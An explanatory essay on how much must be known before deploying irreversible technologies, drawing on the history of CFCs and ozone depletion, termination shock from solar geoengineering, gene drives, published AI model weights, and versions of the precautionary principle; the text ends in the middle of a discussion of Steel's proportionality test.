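# How much must be known before deploying a technology that cannot be undone

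## The question and the technologies it concerns

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that manufacturers adopted in the 1930s as safe refrigerants. Some four decades later, two chemists worked out that CFCs destroy ozone, the gas high in the atmosphere that shields life on land from the sun's ultraviolet light. By then CFCs were in the air from Ireland to Antarctica, and nobody could remove them. The same problem now arises with proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, genetic changes that spread through wild species, hypothetical "mirror" bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses, and AI models that their developers publish for anyone to copy. In each case, the question is how much people must know about a technology's side effects before using it, if a mistake may be permanent.

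### How a safe refrigerant came to destroy ozone

The Belgian chemist Frederic Swarts made the first CFC in 1891. *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (Schummer, 2020) recounts that he filed no patent and saw no commercial use for such an inert compound. In the 1930s a team at General Motors under Thomas Midgley turned his synthesis into an industrial process, and the inertness of CFCs became their selling point. Until then, refrigerators had used ammonia, sulfur dioxide, methyl chloride or dimethyl ether, and a leak could cause fire, explosion or poisoning. CFCs were neither flammable nor poisonous. Manufacturers soon also used them in air conditioners, spray cans, foam rubber and solvents, and yearly output of the two main compounds rose from about 20,000 tonnes in 1945 to more than 800,000 in 1974.

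James Lovelock, an independent British scientist, was the first person to ask where all this gas had gone. He had invented a detector that could detect one part in a trillion, and in 1971 he sailed towards Antarctica to use CFCs as a tracer for how air mixes between the hemispheres. He was not looking for harm. A funding panel had turned him down because its experts thought the measurement impossible. He found CFCs all the way south and concluded that nothing in the lower atmosphere removes them.

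F. Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, read Lovelock's paper and in the autumn of 1973 suggested the fate of CFCs as a topic to his new colleague Mario Molina. They needed four months and no experiments, because other people had already published all the data. CFCs, they reasoned, last 40 to 150 years in the lower air and drift slowly up into the stratosphere, the calm layer between roughly 15 and 50 kilometres. Ultraviolet light there breaks off a chlorine atom, which sets going two reactions:

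Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Ultraviolet light produces the loose oxygen atom in the second line by splitting ordinary oxygen. The two steps together turn one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine comes out unchanged and can keep destroying ozone in this way for years. Molina and Rowland warned in 1974 that the ozone loss would continue for a long time even if production stopped at once, because so much gas was already on its way up.

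Governments acted on CFCs before anyone had measured the damage to the ozone layer. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in December 1978, and in March 1985 a group of states signed a framework convention in Vienna. Two months later British Antarctic Survey scientists reported that ozone over their station at Halley was thinning dramatically every spring. A NASA satellite had been measuring ozone there since 1978, but nobody had raised the alarm. According to RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, the software that processed the satellite's data flagged any reading below 180 Dobson units (the standard measure of how much ozone lies overhead) as suspect. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) lists yearly minima that fell from 194 units in 1979 to 173 in 1982 and 124 in 1985, so the software flagged the readings that mattered most. In 1987 governments agreed the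 Montreal Protocol, a treaty that phases out CFCs and related substances and that every UN member state has since ratified.

The ozone layer is slow to recover. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025), a notice from the UN's weather agency, repeats the 2022 international assessment's estimate that ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. NASA's page of November 2026 puts Antarctic recovery in the 2070s. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, and the agency's scientists still consider the layer on course to heal this century. A NASA researcher estimates that the hole would have been at least a million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals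 had still been at their 2000 peak.

The Montreal Protocol's negotiators exempted ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up as raw material for other products, because they estimated that only 0.5 per cent would escape and that production would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a *Nature Communications* study which finds that this use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 per cent of the chemicals escape. At current rates, the leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

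*Deployment* means putting a technology to use outside a contained test, at a scale meant to have its full effect. CFCs were deployed when refrigerators containing them were sold by the million, not when Swarts made them in a flask. A *downstream effect* is any unintended consequence of a deployment, welcome or harmful, however late or indirect. Ozone loss was a downstream effect of CFCs, and so is their contribution to global warming.

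### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

People can lack knowledge of a technology's downstream effects in different ways, and the remedies differ. Someone who decides under *risk* knows the possible outcomes and the probability of each, as an insurer with decades of records on house fires roughly does. Someone who decides under *uncertainty* can list the outcomes but has no sound way to assign them probabilities. For example, a drug company may suspect that a new compound can damage the liver without knowing in how many patients. Under *ignorance*, the list is incomplete because some of what will happen has not occurred to anyone.

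In the 1930s, the choice of CFCs seemed to carry only a small risk. The makers asked whether the gas would burn or poison people, and they correctly concluded that it would not. Schummer argues that many chemists took a compound's molecular structure to be all they needed to know about it, and since CFC molecules are very simple, knowledge of them seemed complete. It had not occurred to chemists that a compound could have the power to deplete ozone, so they did not ask whether CFCs had it. A far larger budget for toxicity tests would therefore have produced the same verdict with more confidence. Worse, the inertness that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also lets them reach the stratosphere intact.

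By 1973 two chemists could remedy this ignorance with a few months of reading, so presumably somebody could have done it a little earlier. But it could hardly have been done in the 1930s, when much of the relevant chemistry had not been worked out and no instrument could detect the gas in the open air.

After 1974 the problem became largely one of uncertainty. Ozone loss was now a known possibility, and scientists argued about how large it would be. Pielke notes in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that the science became more uncertain in the late 1970s and early 1980s, because researchers were discovering how complicated the processes were. Some ignorance also remained. Molina and Rowland had knowingly left out reactions on the surfaces of particles in the stratosphere, which nobody knew enough about. Those reactions turned out to drive the Antarctic ozone hole, which the two chemists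 had not foreseen.

### How the newer technologies work

*Sunlight reflection*, which many researchers call solar geoengineering, means cooling the Earth by sending some sunlight back to space. The leading candidate for doing this globally is to put fine particles, usually of sulfate, into the stratosphere. In the usual proposal, aircraft release a sulfur gas at high altitude, and the gas turns into tiny droplets that scatter some of the incoming light before it can warm the surface. Burning fossil fuels already puts sulfur particles into the lower atmosphere, where they come down as acid rain within days to weeks. *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?*, by the journalist Roberts (2026), cites a rough estimate that even these short-lived particles offset about 0.5°C of warming. In the stratosphere, particles typically stay 12 to 18 months, because the air there grows warmer with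 height, which keeps the weather below from mixing in and washing them out. The cooling therefore lasts only as long as someone keeps renewing the particles, while carbon dioxide continues to build up and acidify the oceans. Researchers still disagree by a factor of two on some of the basic physics of the particles. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists the impact of such injections on ozone among the subjects of the latest international review.

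A *gene drive* is a genetic element that far more than half of a carrier's offspring inherit, so it spreads through a wild population. Normally, a gene on one chromosome of a pair passes to half the offspring, and if it brings no advantage, it tends to stay about as rare as it began. Many laboratory-built drives raise that share with CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence. The drive cuts the partner chromosome at the matching spot, and the cell repairs the break by copying the sequence from the intact chromosome, including the drive. The animal then has two copies and passes one to nearly all its offspring.

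The arithmetic of this is striking. Let *p* be the share of chromosomes in a population that carry the drive, and suppose that animals mate at random, that the copying never fails and that the drive does its carriers no harm. An animal can then pass on a drive-free chromosome only if both of its own were free of the drive, so the drive-free share squares with each generation:

1 − *p*′ = (1 − *p*)²

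If the drive starts on one chromosome in a hundred, it is on about 72 per cent of them after seven generations and on more than 99.9 per cent after ten. Real drives spread less well, because copying sometimes fails, carriers may be weaker and populations can evolve resistance. Still, a small release can be enough to spread the drive through a population, and the drive can travel wherever its carriers mate.

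An AI model spreads as a file. The file holds the model's *weights*, the numbers set by training, often many billions of them, which determine what the model produces from a given input. With a *hosted model*, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, where users send requests and receive answers. The developer can watch how people use the model, shut out an abuser, repair a fault or switch the model off. *Open weights* are weights that the developer has published for anyone to download, run and alter. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, points out that a developer who publishes weights gives up control over users and the ability to see what they do. A website can remove the file, but people who have already downloaded it can pass it on by other means. The company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single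 party controls.

Much of the value of open weights comes from this loss of control. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending patient records elsewhere. Speakers of a language that the developer neglected can train the model further on their own texts, for a small fraction of the cost of building one from scratch. Others can also use further training to remove the safeguards, then share the result. Users get past the safeguards of hosted models too, but the developer can still respond when they do.

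### Two opposed answers

One answer is that nobody should release anything irreversible until people understand its effects. Waiting means losing the benefits of the years spent waiting, but a permanent mistake harms everyone who comes later, and they had no say in it. Midgley's team had good evidence of safety on every count they thought of, yet the Antarctic ozone layer will need until the 2070s to recover, some 140 years after the first industrial production. Even that outcome was lucky, because two chemists found the mechanism before anyone had measured the loss, whereas people usually notice a harm first and then look for its cause, as Schummer observes. Joe Farman, one of the discoverers of the ozone hole, credits the apparent escape to "good fortune rather than good judgement" in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*. Supporters of the precautionary principle, a family of rules that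 call for protective action against serious possible harm before the harm is proven, are also reluctant to rely on luck.

The opposite answer is that such understanding comes only with use, and that delay also does harm. Its defenders can point out that Lovelock could trace CFCs around the globe only because industry had already released so much of them. Schummer wants scientists to look much harder for hazards but accepts that the search has no natural end, because chemists would have to try every combination of substances under every condition. If there are outcomes nobody has thought of, no researcher can certify that the list is complete, so a rule of waiting for full understanding would forbid every irreversible deployment. In the 1930s, such a rule would have prolonged the use of refrigerators that could leak sulfur dioxide or methyl chloride into homes.

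Both halves of this argument recur with the newer technologies. NTIA warns that evidence strong enough to justify restricting open weights might appear only after the models are released. On sunlight reflection, Dakota Gruener, who runs the research non-profit Reflective, told Roberts that even the fastest possible cuts in emissions will not be fast enough, and that the field is not on course to learn in time whether stratospheric particles could help. Gruener concludes that research should speed up, but she does not call for deployment. Her point about time holds either way, because the climate keeps warming while researchers study the remedy.

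The history of CFCs does not settle the dispute, partly because people had time to correct the mistake. The damage built up over decades, governments could start by restricting spray cans, where substitutes for CFCs existed, and a factory that stopped production stopped adding to the problem. By contrast, a gene drive can keep spreading after the laboratory that made it has closed, and people can keep copying a published AI model after its developer regrets releasing it.

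## What makes an intervention irreversible

Whether the use of CFCs was irreversible depends on which part of it is meant. Their production could be reversed, their release could not, and the damage to the ozone layer lies somewhere in between. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues note in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* that the word has become prominent in research on climate tipping points, degraded ecosystems and shrinking ice. A rule that demands more knowledge before irreversible steps is of little use until people can tell which steps are irreversible.

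### Four questions behind one word

In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible". He asks what each sense applies to and whether it evaluates those things or only describes them. In the thermodynamic sense, stirring milk into coffee is irreversible because the two will not separate again, and saying so implies nothing good or bad. A doctor who calls nerve damage irreversible means that the patient will not regain a function worth having, so the medical sense assumes a view of what a body should be able to do. In economics, an investment is irreversible if the investor cannot get the money back. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives advertising as an example. Office computers are a partly irreversible investment because they sell second-hand for much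 less than they cost.

For technologies that act on the whole planet or spread by themselves, it helps to split "irreversible" into four questions: whether anyone can stop the activity, whether anyone can remove what was released, whether anyone can undo its effects, and how much money and time that would take. A farmer who sprays a long-lasting pesticide can stop tomorrow, but the residue stays in the soil. He may be able to dig out the soil and replace it, at great expense. This would not bring back the birds that died from eating poisoned worms, although birds from neighbouring land may replace them within a few years.

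Sometimes people could undo an effect without removing its cause. *Stopping solar geoengineering through technical means* (Parker, Horton and Keith, 2018) discusses two kinds of proposal for counteracting sunlight reflection. One would neutralise the reflecting particles, and the other would leave them in place and warm the planet in another way. The mere possibility of such countermeasures might deter a country from starting solar geoengineering alone, or it might make relations between states more dangerous.

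Irreversibility comes in degrees. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, defines reversibility as "the ability to maintain and to restore the functional performance of a system". His scale runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with full irreversibility at the far end. A decision's place on the scale depends on how long its impacts last, how much it costs to revoke, and whether anything can substitute for what was lost. What counts as a substitute depends partly on people's values. If a city fells an avenue of old lime trees and plants new ones, the new trees will give the same shade in forty years, which is enough for a resident who wanted shade but not for one who valued the original trees.

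| Technology | Can anyone stop the activity? | Can anyone remove what they released? | Can anyone undo the effects? | At what cost, and how fast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratospheric particles | Yes, by grounding the aircraft | They fall out by themselves | The cooling fades, but harm to ecosystems in the meantime may last | Quick for slight cooling; a safe exit from strong cooling takes decades |
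| Gene drive | The laboratory can stop its releases, but the drive spreads without them | Hardly, except perhaps through a second genetic release | Uncertain, and impossible if a species has died out | Unknown |
| CFCs | Yes, by switching to substitutes | No; they last 40 to 150 years in the lower air | The ozone layer recovers as chlorine declines | Several decades, even with a working treaty |
| Published model weights | The developer can stop distributing the file, but others can go on running and sharing it | No, because nobody can find every copy | Depends on what people did with the model | No known price recovers every copy |
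| Hosted model | Yes, by switching it off | Yes, unless someone has copied the weights | Not what users have already done with its answers | Quick, but costly if people have come to depend on it |

Even the hosted model, the easiest of the five to withdraw, leaves effects behind. If a swindler has used it to write letters that cheated somebody out of their savings, switching it off does not return the money. But it does prevent further fraud with that model, which puts an upper limit on the harm. Published weights and gene drives have no such limit. Somebody has to choose to copy a model file and run it, whereas a gene drive spreads as long as the animals mate.

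### Termination shock

Sunlight reflection is among the most reversible technologies in the table if we consider only the particles. But if a programme has kept the Earth a degree cooler for decades, the greenhouse gases that would have warmed it are still in the air when the flights end. The planet then warms towards the temperature it would have reached without the programme, and much of that warming happens in years instead of decades. *Termination shock* is the fast warming that would follow a sudden stop to large-scale sunlight reflection.

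Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, work out how fast this would happen. The particles do not all come down together. Parker and Irvine take from observations of volcanic eruptions that the quantity decays with a time constant of about one year, so that after *t* years the share still aloft is roughly

*e*^(−*t*)

About 92 per cent of the material remains after a month, half after a little over eight months, and 37 per cent after a year. Temperature responds even more slowly because the oceans take time to warm. When modellers suddenly change the Earth's heat balance, about a quarter of the eventual temperature change occurs within a year, half within a decade and three quarters within a century. Suddenly ending one degree of cooling would therefore add about half a degree in the first decade. That matches the peak rate of warming in a very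 high emissions scenario, and it would add to the warming already under way.

A team of ecologists and climate scientists estimated in 2018 what such a stop would mean for wildlife. They ran four climate models three times each. In their scenario, carbon dioxide emissions peak around 2040. Injections of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere above the equator begin in 2020 and end overnight in 2070. They add five million tonnes a year, about a quarter of what the volcano Pinatubo emitted in 1991. The team compared this with a scenario that had the same carbon dioxide emissions but no injections. They chose an abrupt start and end because they wanted an upper bound on what wildlife would have to endure.

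They measured the warming as a speed. A species that needs a certain temperature must move as its climate moves, and the required speed is

speed (km per year) = warming (°C per year) ÷ temperature gradient (°C per km)

If a plain warms by 0.05°C a year and each kilometre towards the pole is 0.005°C cooler, an animal has to move ten kilometres a year to stay at the same temperature. Temperature drops much faster with distance up a mountain, so a short climb may be enough.

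In the ten years after the particle injections stop, temperature zones shift at a median speed of 10.4 kilometres a year on land and 12.8 in the ocean. That is more than four times the speed of recent decades on land and more than six times in the ocean. It is also almost three times the speed under the same emissions without particles. Animals have so far followed the warming at about 1.7 kilometres a year on average. In the regions richest in mammals, temperature zones would move faster than 93 per cent of the sampled mammal species typically disperse. The Forum for Climate Engineering Assessment's *Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, a post by one of the research team, concludes that this would probably drive many species to extinction.

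That last step goes beyond what the team measured. Speeds show how much pressure a species is under, but a species that lives well below its heat limit can stay put for a while. The post also says not every scheme would harm wildlife, since cooling could help some ecosystems that heat threatens. Above all, the models assume that someone stops the injections overnight and nobody resumes them, and they include no estimate of how likely that is.

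Parker and Irvine address this gap, although they submitted their paper before the wildlife study appeared. They argue that a shock occurs only if the cooling is large, ends suddenly, and stays off for many months or longer. If 0.2°C of extra warming per decade is the most that people will accept, a programme that cools the planet by less than about 0.4°C can safely be switched off, because about half the response arrives within a decade. Stronger cooling would have to be phased out gradually, over fifty years for each degree, to keep the extra warming to 0.2°C per decade.

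Stopping the flights causes substantial warming only if the stop lasts, so operators have time to recover. If someone resumes the flights within a few months, temperatures will hardly have risen. SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?*, an explainer on an information site about sunlight reflection, gives a longer limit of a year or two. To cause a lasting stop, a terrorist attack would have to disable most of a fleet of hundreds of aircraft at many airfields and also prevent anyone else from replacing them. Parker and Irvine therefore recommend keeping spare aircraft in several countries. They assume that a very large programme would cost $50 billion for equipment and $12.5 billion a year to run, which is at the top of the range of estimates. Even if the programme cost $50 billion in a year, world output would have to fall by more than 90 per cent before this exceeded 1 per cent of the remaining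 output of the twenty largest economies. By comparison, the Second World War cut Europe's output by 21 per cent.

Parker and Irvine suggest that a government opposed to a solar geoengineering programme would want an orderly end to it, just as an opponent of a nuclear power station wants a shutdown rather than a meltdown. A government that did want a sudden stop would have to impose it on every other country able to fly the aircraft. They acknowledge that having many countries able to continue the programme protects the world from an accidental stop but also makes a deliberate one harder, which could lock humanity into a programme that turns out to be harmful. If many powerful states can keep it going, a poor country whose rains it disrupts cannot end it.

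Tang and Kemp (2024), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, doubt that the backups would work when needed. They find no known side effect of the particles that seems capable of directly causing a global catastrophe, but they worry that a catastrophe with another cause would also stop the flights. A solar storm like that of 1859 could knock out electricity and navigation in many countries at once for months or years, and spare aircraft on another continent help only against local failures. After a nuclear war or a severe pandemic, governments would have more urgent things to do. Tang and Kemp also don't trust governments to buy protection just because it is cheap. During the COVID-19 pandemic, three billion extra vaccine doses would have brought benefits of $17.4 trillion for at most $120 billion, yet production still fell far short.

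Parker and Irvine concede that a global calamity could defeat any backup, so much of the disagreement is about how likely one is. Tang and Kemp cite a model that puts the chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.9 per cent a year. If that rate held for the fifty years it takes to phase out one degree of cooling, the chance of such a war in that time would be about 36 per cent. For a large solar storm they cite estimates from 0.46 to 20.3 per cent over roughly the next decade, which would give anything from 2 to 68 per cent over fifty years. Those estimates are too far apart to deserve much weight. But a risk that seems negligible in a single year can become considerable over half a century, and shortening the phase-out would make the warming faster.

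Parker and Irvine are right, then, to reject the claim that "once you start, you cannot stop." A programme that cools the planet by a few tenths of a degree can end at any time, and a larger one can end slowly. But they say only that a robust system is possible, not that anyone would build it, and they do not establish that a large programme would end well in practice. Strong cooling is reversible only if several states keep the equipment, the money and some willingness to cooperate for decades, even after they no longer want the programme.

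### Permanent losses and serious ones

A sceptic may object that the distinction is meaningless because everything is irreversible. Sunstein gives the examples of someone who spends an afternoon playing tennis instead of working and a couple who holiday in Greece. None of them can get that time back to spend it differently. Practically every real process, including boiling an egg, is also irreversible in the thermodynamic sense.

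Sunstein replies that the answer depends on how one describes the act. A government that builds a highway in May can never undo having used the land that way in May, but it can demolish the highway later and clear the land. So anyone who calls a deployment irreversible has to say which state they want to restore. For CFCs, it is the ozone layer as it was in 1980. For a gene drive, it might be a population without the new gene, or just one that plays the same role in its ecosystem, which may be far easier to restore.

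Permanence alone also doesn't justify special caution. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but it isn't serious enough to call for a precautionary principle. Sunstein says the same of losing a very small forest without wildlife, but not of losing a large forest full of animals. In his view, irreversibility makes a serious harm worse but doesn't make a trivial harm serious. He compares this to the rule that courts grant an emergency order only against harm that is both irreparable and serious. The same reasoning applies to newer technologies. A gene drive that left a harmless stretch of DNA in every mosquito of a species would cause a permanent change that might not matter. If an AI model is too weak to do anything dangerous, the fact that its weights would circulate forever once released is no reason to keep them secret.

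Although much depends on how serious a harm is, whether it can be reversed also matters, for two reasons. First, people who can reverse a harm have the chance to learn from it and change course, and economists put a value on keeping such choices open. Second, some things are irreplaceable, which is harder to express in money. Sunstein points out that people who mourn a species mean that it was one of a kind as well as valuable, so no sum of money and no other species can replace it. He does not conclude that a species is infinitely valuable, and people can still decide to risk one for something they value more, but they should understand that they could not replace it.

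A loss can also count as irreparable when the available remedies are inadequate, according to Sunstein (2018) in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*. He adds that outsiders may never know whether a remedy is adequate. For example, a government that relocates a fishing village after its reef has died may consider the matter settled, but the villagers are better placed to judge whether relocation was enough.

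### What waiting destroys for good

The other objection is more troublesome because it accepts that irreversible harm matters and holds that both acting and holding back can cause it. Sunstein writes of "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". A country that gives up fossil fuels may build more nuclear power stations, which carry lasting dangers, and it cannot recover the money it spends on the change. But the *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's panel of climate scientists, treats it as almost certain that 22 per cent of the carbon dioxide people emit will remain in the air for thousands of years. Species may die out from heat while researchers study particles in a laboratory, and that loss is as permanent as extinction after a termination shock. If a gene drive against the mosquitoes that carry malaria would work, people will die during each further year of testing whom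 it could have saved.

This is a strong argument against treating delay as the safe option by default, but its force in a particular case depends on facts that its supporters have to supply. A loss counts against waiting only if the deployment would have prevented it and nothing else would have done so equally well. Deaths from malaria during a trial count in full if the drive works and bed nets and medicines cannot reach the same people, and for less if they can. The wildlife study's results for sunlight reflection are mixed. In the regions richest in species, the particles at first cut the speed at which land animals had to move to close to zero. The planet stayed cooler after that, but greenhouse gases kept accumulating, and within decades animals had to move about as fast as they would have without the particles.

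People who delay a gene drive can still release it next year, though they cannot bring back those who died in the meantime, whereas people who release it may have no way to remove it. This favours delay when the losses from waiting grow slowly, but haste makes more sense when the thing worth saving is about to disappear. A coral reef with ten years left does not benefit from a decision made twenty years from now. Either choice can cause irreversible loss, so pointing that out does not settle which is better. Advocates of each have to say how much would be lost, how likely the loss is and whether anyone could repair it.

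### The definition that remains

A deployment is *irreversible* if nobody can undo its important effects at bearable cost within a time that matters to those affected. The word "important" excludes trivial cases, such as having a wisdom tooth removed or taking a holiday in Greece. The definition refers to effects because a released substance can vanish and leave damage behind, or remain and do no harm. Including cost and time makes irreversibility a matter of degree that depends on who is affected. The WMO expects the Antarctic ozone layer to recover around 2066, which is very soon on a geological scale, but someone born in 1985, the year the hole was discovered, will be 81 by then.

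Such a definition contains value judgements, as the medical sense of "irreversible" does. People will disagree about what is important or bearable, but they will at least be disagreeing about something specific. The definition also does not settle whether to deploy a technology, since a society may accept an irreversible deployment to prevent a worse irreversible loss.

A deployment can also become irreversible after it has begun, without anyone deciding that it should. A sunlight reflection programme might start small and offset only the new warming of each decade, at 0.2°C per decade. In its first years, the operators could ground the aircraft with little effect on the climate. After about twenty years, the programme would offset 0.4°C, the level at which Parker and Irvine estimate that a sudden stop becomes dangerous. After fifty years, it would offset 1°C, and ending it safely would take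 another fifty.

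## What the precautionary principle requires us to know

People who want a rule for irreversible decisions usually turn to the precautionary principle, whose many versions share the idea "better safe than sorry". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* cites the history of materials such as asbestos as one reason for wanting such a principle. Regulators disregarded the danger because nobody had proved that asbestos caused lung disease, and the proof came too late to prevent severe damage. Few people now defend that delay, but it is much harder to agree on how little evidence should have been enough, because a rule of acting on every suspicion would also have stopped many harmless materials.

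### Damage, knowledge and remedy

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson proposed a way to compare these rules. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) summarises his proposal, in which every version has three parts. The damage condition specifies the harm the rule is meant to prevent. The knowledge condition specifies how much people must know about the link between the activity and that harm before the rule applies. The remedy is the action to take then, such as banning the activity, regulating it or paying for research into alternatives. "Ban a pesticide if there is good evidence that it kills bees" and "pay for a study if someone suspects that a pesticide kills bees" have the same damage condition but different knowledge conditions and remedies, so they would affect farming very differently.

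For a technology that cannot be recalled, it helps to ask both how much evidence of danger triggers the precautionary principle and how much evidence of safety then allows deployment. The two amounts can be very different. A fire inspector may visit a restaurant after one anonymous complaint and still let it open the same evening if the exits are clear.

The UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982), a non-binding resolution, contains one of the most demanding versions of the precautionary principle. Paragraph 11 sets stricter rules for activities that look more dangerous. People should avoid those likely to damage nature irreversibly. If an activity is likely to pose a significant risk, its proponents must first examine it exhaustively and show that the benefits outweigh the potential damage, and "where potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should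 not proceed". If an activity merely may disturb nature, they need only assess the consequences beforehand and plan to keep the harm small. The Charter therefore doesn't require full understanding of every new activity. Where it does, the requirement is almost impossible to meet, because nobody can be sure they have found every potential adverse effect.

Ten years later, governments agreed to a much weaker rule in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. As Turner and Hartzell point out, someone who takes no precautions at all still complies, provided that they don't appeal to scientific uncertainty. Principle 15 also sets no safety standard for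 people who want to go ahead.

In 1998, 32 treaty negotiators, activists, scholars and scientists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in the United States, and drew up a stronger statement. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) gives the text, which calls for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment, even if some causes and effects are not fully established. The statement puts the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity and does not require the harm to be serious or irreversible. Taken literally, it covers a gardener with a small bottle of weed killer, an example Turner and Hartzell use to show how hard it is to tell where environmental harm begins.

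The principle is binding in EU law, though the treaty that prescribes it does not define it. In 2000 the European Commission explained that it applies where a preliminary scientific evaluation gives "reasonable grounds for concern". Davies and Vinders (2025), in *Geoengineering, the Precautionary Principle, and the Search For Climate Safety*, describe how the courts have interpreted it. A purely hypothetical fear is not enough, and if science has established the danger beyond realistic doubt, lawyers call the response prevention rather than precaution. Between these limits, officials must survey the existing science as completely as they can before they decide, but which risks to accept remains a political choice. *An empirical study of the use of the precautionary principle*, a Cranfield University review of eight directives or regulations and seven court or council decisions, nevertheless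 found considerable variation in how the legislation applied the principle.

| Version | Damage | Evidence of danger that triggers it | Remedy | Knowledge needed to go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Charter for Nature, 11(b) | Significant risk to nature | The activity is likely to pose the risk | Exhaustive examination, and a halt if doubts remain | Full understanding of potential adverse effects, and proof that benefits outweigh the damage |
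| Rio Declaration, Principle 15 | Serious or irreversible damage | A threat, short of full certainty | Cost-effective measures, with no delay on grounds of uncertainty | None stated |
| Wingspread Statement | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, with some causes and effects still unproven | Precautionary measures of no stated kind | Enough to meet the proponent's burden of proof, with no stated standard |
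| EU law | Substantial harm | Scientific grounds for concern | A survey of the science, then proportionate and reviewable measures | As complete a survey as possible, then a political judgement |

None of the four rules would have stopped CFCs in the 1930s to protect the ozone layer, because nobody yet suspected a threat to it. After Molina and Rowland's warning in 1974, the rules would have led to different decisions. Under today's EU test, officials could have acted at once, because the warning had a scientific basis. Under Principle 15, governments could not have waited until the loss was measured, but they would have had to take only cost-effective measures, such as banning CFCs in spray cans. Under the Charter, anyone who judged the risk likely would have had to stop the whole industry until scientists fully understood the stratosphere. Precautionary rules can therefore help with uncertainty,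 but they do little about ignorance, because nobody can weigh the evidence for a harm that no one has thought of.

Choosing a remedy also requires knowledge. Turner and Hartzell distinguish four remedies: abstaining from the activity, making the harm less likely, reducing its extent, and repairing it afterwards. An irreversible deployment rules out repair. Making the harm less likely or smaller requires some understanding of its cause, which people may lack. Abstaining is often the only remedy they can choose without that understanding. This may explain why precaution so often becomes a call for a ban when the technology is new and the harm would be permanent.

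### The objection that it forbids every option

A rule meant to stop harms that nobody suspects would have to require precautions on the bare possibility of harm. Manson considered such a rule, which he called the "catastrophe principle." It requires people to take precautions against any activity that might, for all anyone knows, cause a catastrophe. He compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in the Christian God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. Critics of the wager answer that, for all anyone knows, God punishes those who believe out of prudence. Similarly, a precaution might itself cause a catastrophe. A government that had banned CFCs in 1930 on the bare possibility of disaster could not have ruled out that worse refrigeration would spoil food and start an epidemic.

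Cass Sunstein's objection is broader, because it doesn't require the harm to be catastrophic. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002), he calls it sensible to hold that regulators may act without decisive evidence of harm. His target is a strong version, which he defined in a book of 2005. The argument, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, runs roughly like this:

1. The strong principle requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive.
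2. Every course of action carries such a risk, including regulating and doing nothing.
3. The principle therefore forbids both regulating and not regulating.
4. Governments have to do one or the other.
5. A rule that forbids every option cannot guide a decision, so governments should reject it.

The argument is valid, so a defender of the principle has to deny one of its premises. The economist Alan Randall replies that hardly anyone holds the principle described in the first premise, because most versions apply only to severe dangers. That is true of the Rio Declaration and EU law, but less so of the Wingspread Statement, which comes close to what Sunstein describes. Randall adds that Sunstein tacitly treats the risks of acting and of refraining as equal, whereas studies of past cases usually find them unequal. But Randall relies on a collection of cases in which people ignored early warnings.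 These cases show that delay in heeding a warning can be disastrous, and they are a poor guide to how often a false alarm does more harm than the thing it warned about.

The second premise matters more. If any speculation counts as evidence, every option is risky, and restricting the rule to catastrophes does not help, because people can imagine catastrophes as easily as small accidents. Only a stricter knowledge condition can distinguish between the options, but it must not be too strict. Turner and Hartzell warn that the more evidence is required to establish a threat, the less useful the rule is under scientific uncertainty, the situation it was meant for. A defender of the principle needs a standard between these extremes and a reason for setting it there.

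### Steel's test of consistency and Gardiner's narrower rule

Sunstein also complains that weak versions of the principle, such as Principle 15, are trivial because everyone already accepts that action need not wait for absolute proof. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in work of 2013 and 2014, disputes this. He treats the weak principle as a rule about other rules, under which governments should not adopt decision procedures that let scientific uncertainty block any response to a serious threat. Some procedures violate even this weak principle, such as a law that lets an agency restrict a material like asbestos only after proving that it causes disease.

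Steel answers the charge that the precautionary principle leads to paralysis with a two-part test of proportionality. The first part, consistency, allows a version of the principle to recommend a precaution only if the same version does not also forbid that precaution. The second, efficiency, requires preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass the first.

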